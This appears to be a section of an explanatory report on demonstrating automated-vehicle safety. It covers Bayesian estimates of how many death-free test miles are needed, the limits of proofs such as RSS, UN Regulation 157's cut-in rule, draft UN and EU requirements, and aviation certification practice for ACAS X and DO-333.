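Suppose an engineer wants to show that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate p, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before testing, the engineer is confident to degree θ that the car's rate is at most ε, a tenth of p. Many different beliefs fit that description. To avoid optimism, the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence. In that belief, a good car has a rate of exactly ε, and a bad car has a rate only just above p, which makes it as hard as possible to expose.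 After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is good are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

The table shows how many miles without a death it takes to reach 95% confidence.

| Confidence before testing | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

An engineer who is already 90% confident needs almost 200 million fewer test miles, or about 72% less testing, than Kalra and Paddock's figure, which uses no prior confidence. An engineer who is only 50% confident needs slightly more miles than their figure, because the method's pessimistic assumptions add more miles than the weak prior removes.

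A proof can justify a high starting figure only for what it covers. An engineer may be practically certain that an RSS proof is correct, but θ must also account for the chance that other drivers exceed the assumed bounds, that the cameras miss a pedestrian, or that the car fails in a way nobody modelled. If the engineer is only 80% sure of the perception system, a perfect proof about braking cannot raise θ for the whole car above 80%.

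The saving also depends on there being no deaths. After a death, the confidence falls to zero, because the most pessimistic belief is that good cars never kill anybody, so the car must be bad. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by also assuming a minimum failure rate above zero, since no car is perfect.

### What regulators require

Regulators already use simple safety properties with explicit bounds. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is more than

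v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The other vehicle must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 m. That is exactly the distance a car needs to match the other's speed if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. The manufacturer is not responsible for closer cut-ins, so this rule, like RSS, draws a line between crashes a car must prevent and those it may not be able to.

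The regulation lets manufacturers support their safety case with simulation, but they must validate the simulator for the relevant scenarios by comparing its results with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the regulation's own track tests. European Union rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles require more detail. Manufacturers must show what their simulation tools can represent and how accurate they are, and that the software is correct, its users are competent, and the tools suit their purpose.

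In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems that extends this approach beyond lane keeping. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles on the road and report problems. A proof could support part of the safety case, but under the draft it cannot replace tests and monitoring.

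Aviation standards are more prescriptive. As Katz and colleagues explain, the standards for ACAS X include the computer code for its logic and the performance that equipment must achieve in tests. Each manufacturer then has to show that its unit complies and that it works when installed in a particular type of aircraft. After approval, the equipment broadcasts a report of every serious alert in flight, which researchers and regulators use to look for faults.

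The aviation software standard DO-333 allows formal analysis to replace some tests, but developers must still test the finished program on the computer that will run it. Its methods rely on engineers tracing each part of a program to a written requirement, which they cannot do for the individual weights of a neural network. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European aviation regulator therefore asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and to show that their data covers those conditions. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying such components will require new regulatory processes.
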